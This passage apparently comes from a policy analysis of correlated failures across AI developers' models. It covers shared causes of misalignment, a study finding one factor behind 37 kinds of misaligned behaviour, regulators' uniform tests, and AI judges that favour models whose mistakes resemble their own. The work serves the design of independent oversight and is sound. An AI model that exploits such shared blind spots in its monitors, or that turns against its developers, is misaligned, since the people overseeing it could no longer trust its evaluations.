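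The largest uncertainty is whether mistakes on tests are good evidence about failures of alignment. Two models can get the same fact wrong because they were trained on the same websites, and this need not mean that both would turn against their developers. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is more directly relevant because it tested models for 37 kinds of misaligned behaviour. A single underlying factor explained 60% of the variation between models, so a model that did badly on one kind tended to do badly on others. This suggests that several safeguards within one model could fail together, but it is weaker evidence about whether different developers' models would.

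There are good reasons to expect that models from different developers might fail in the same ways. The leading developers all pretrain on much of the same public text and then use reinforcement learning. They hire one another's researchers, and some train on the answers of others' models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that when any frontier model shows serious misalignment, other developers should explain why they don't expect it in theirs. The reason given is that known causes of misalignment, such as rewards that fail to capture what developers want, are not specific to one company's training methods.

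Other causes of failure differ between companies. One developer may skip a test to meet a deadline, misread a warning or leave a bug in its training software. These failures are closer to independent, and they are the ones a more careful developer could avoid. If the main danger is instead a flaw in the method everyone uses, finding a different method matters more than reducing the number of attempts.

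Regulation can create shared causes of failure even if no companies merge. If a licensing agency uses the same tests for every model, the approved models may all share flaws that those tests miss. Plan A's public research could have a similar effect. An agency could reduce the problem by varying its tests, keeping some secret and asking several evaluators to design their own.

The same applies to AI systems that check other AI systems. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This problem would be especially severe for a central project that used its own models as inspectors, and using a rival's frontier model instead might help only a little.

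Weaker models with different training could be more useful. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges. Six frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. The addition also raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, even though the added judges were much less accurate on their own. But a more varied panel is not always more accurate, since GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.
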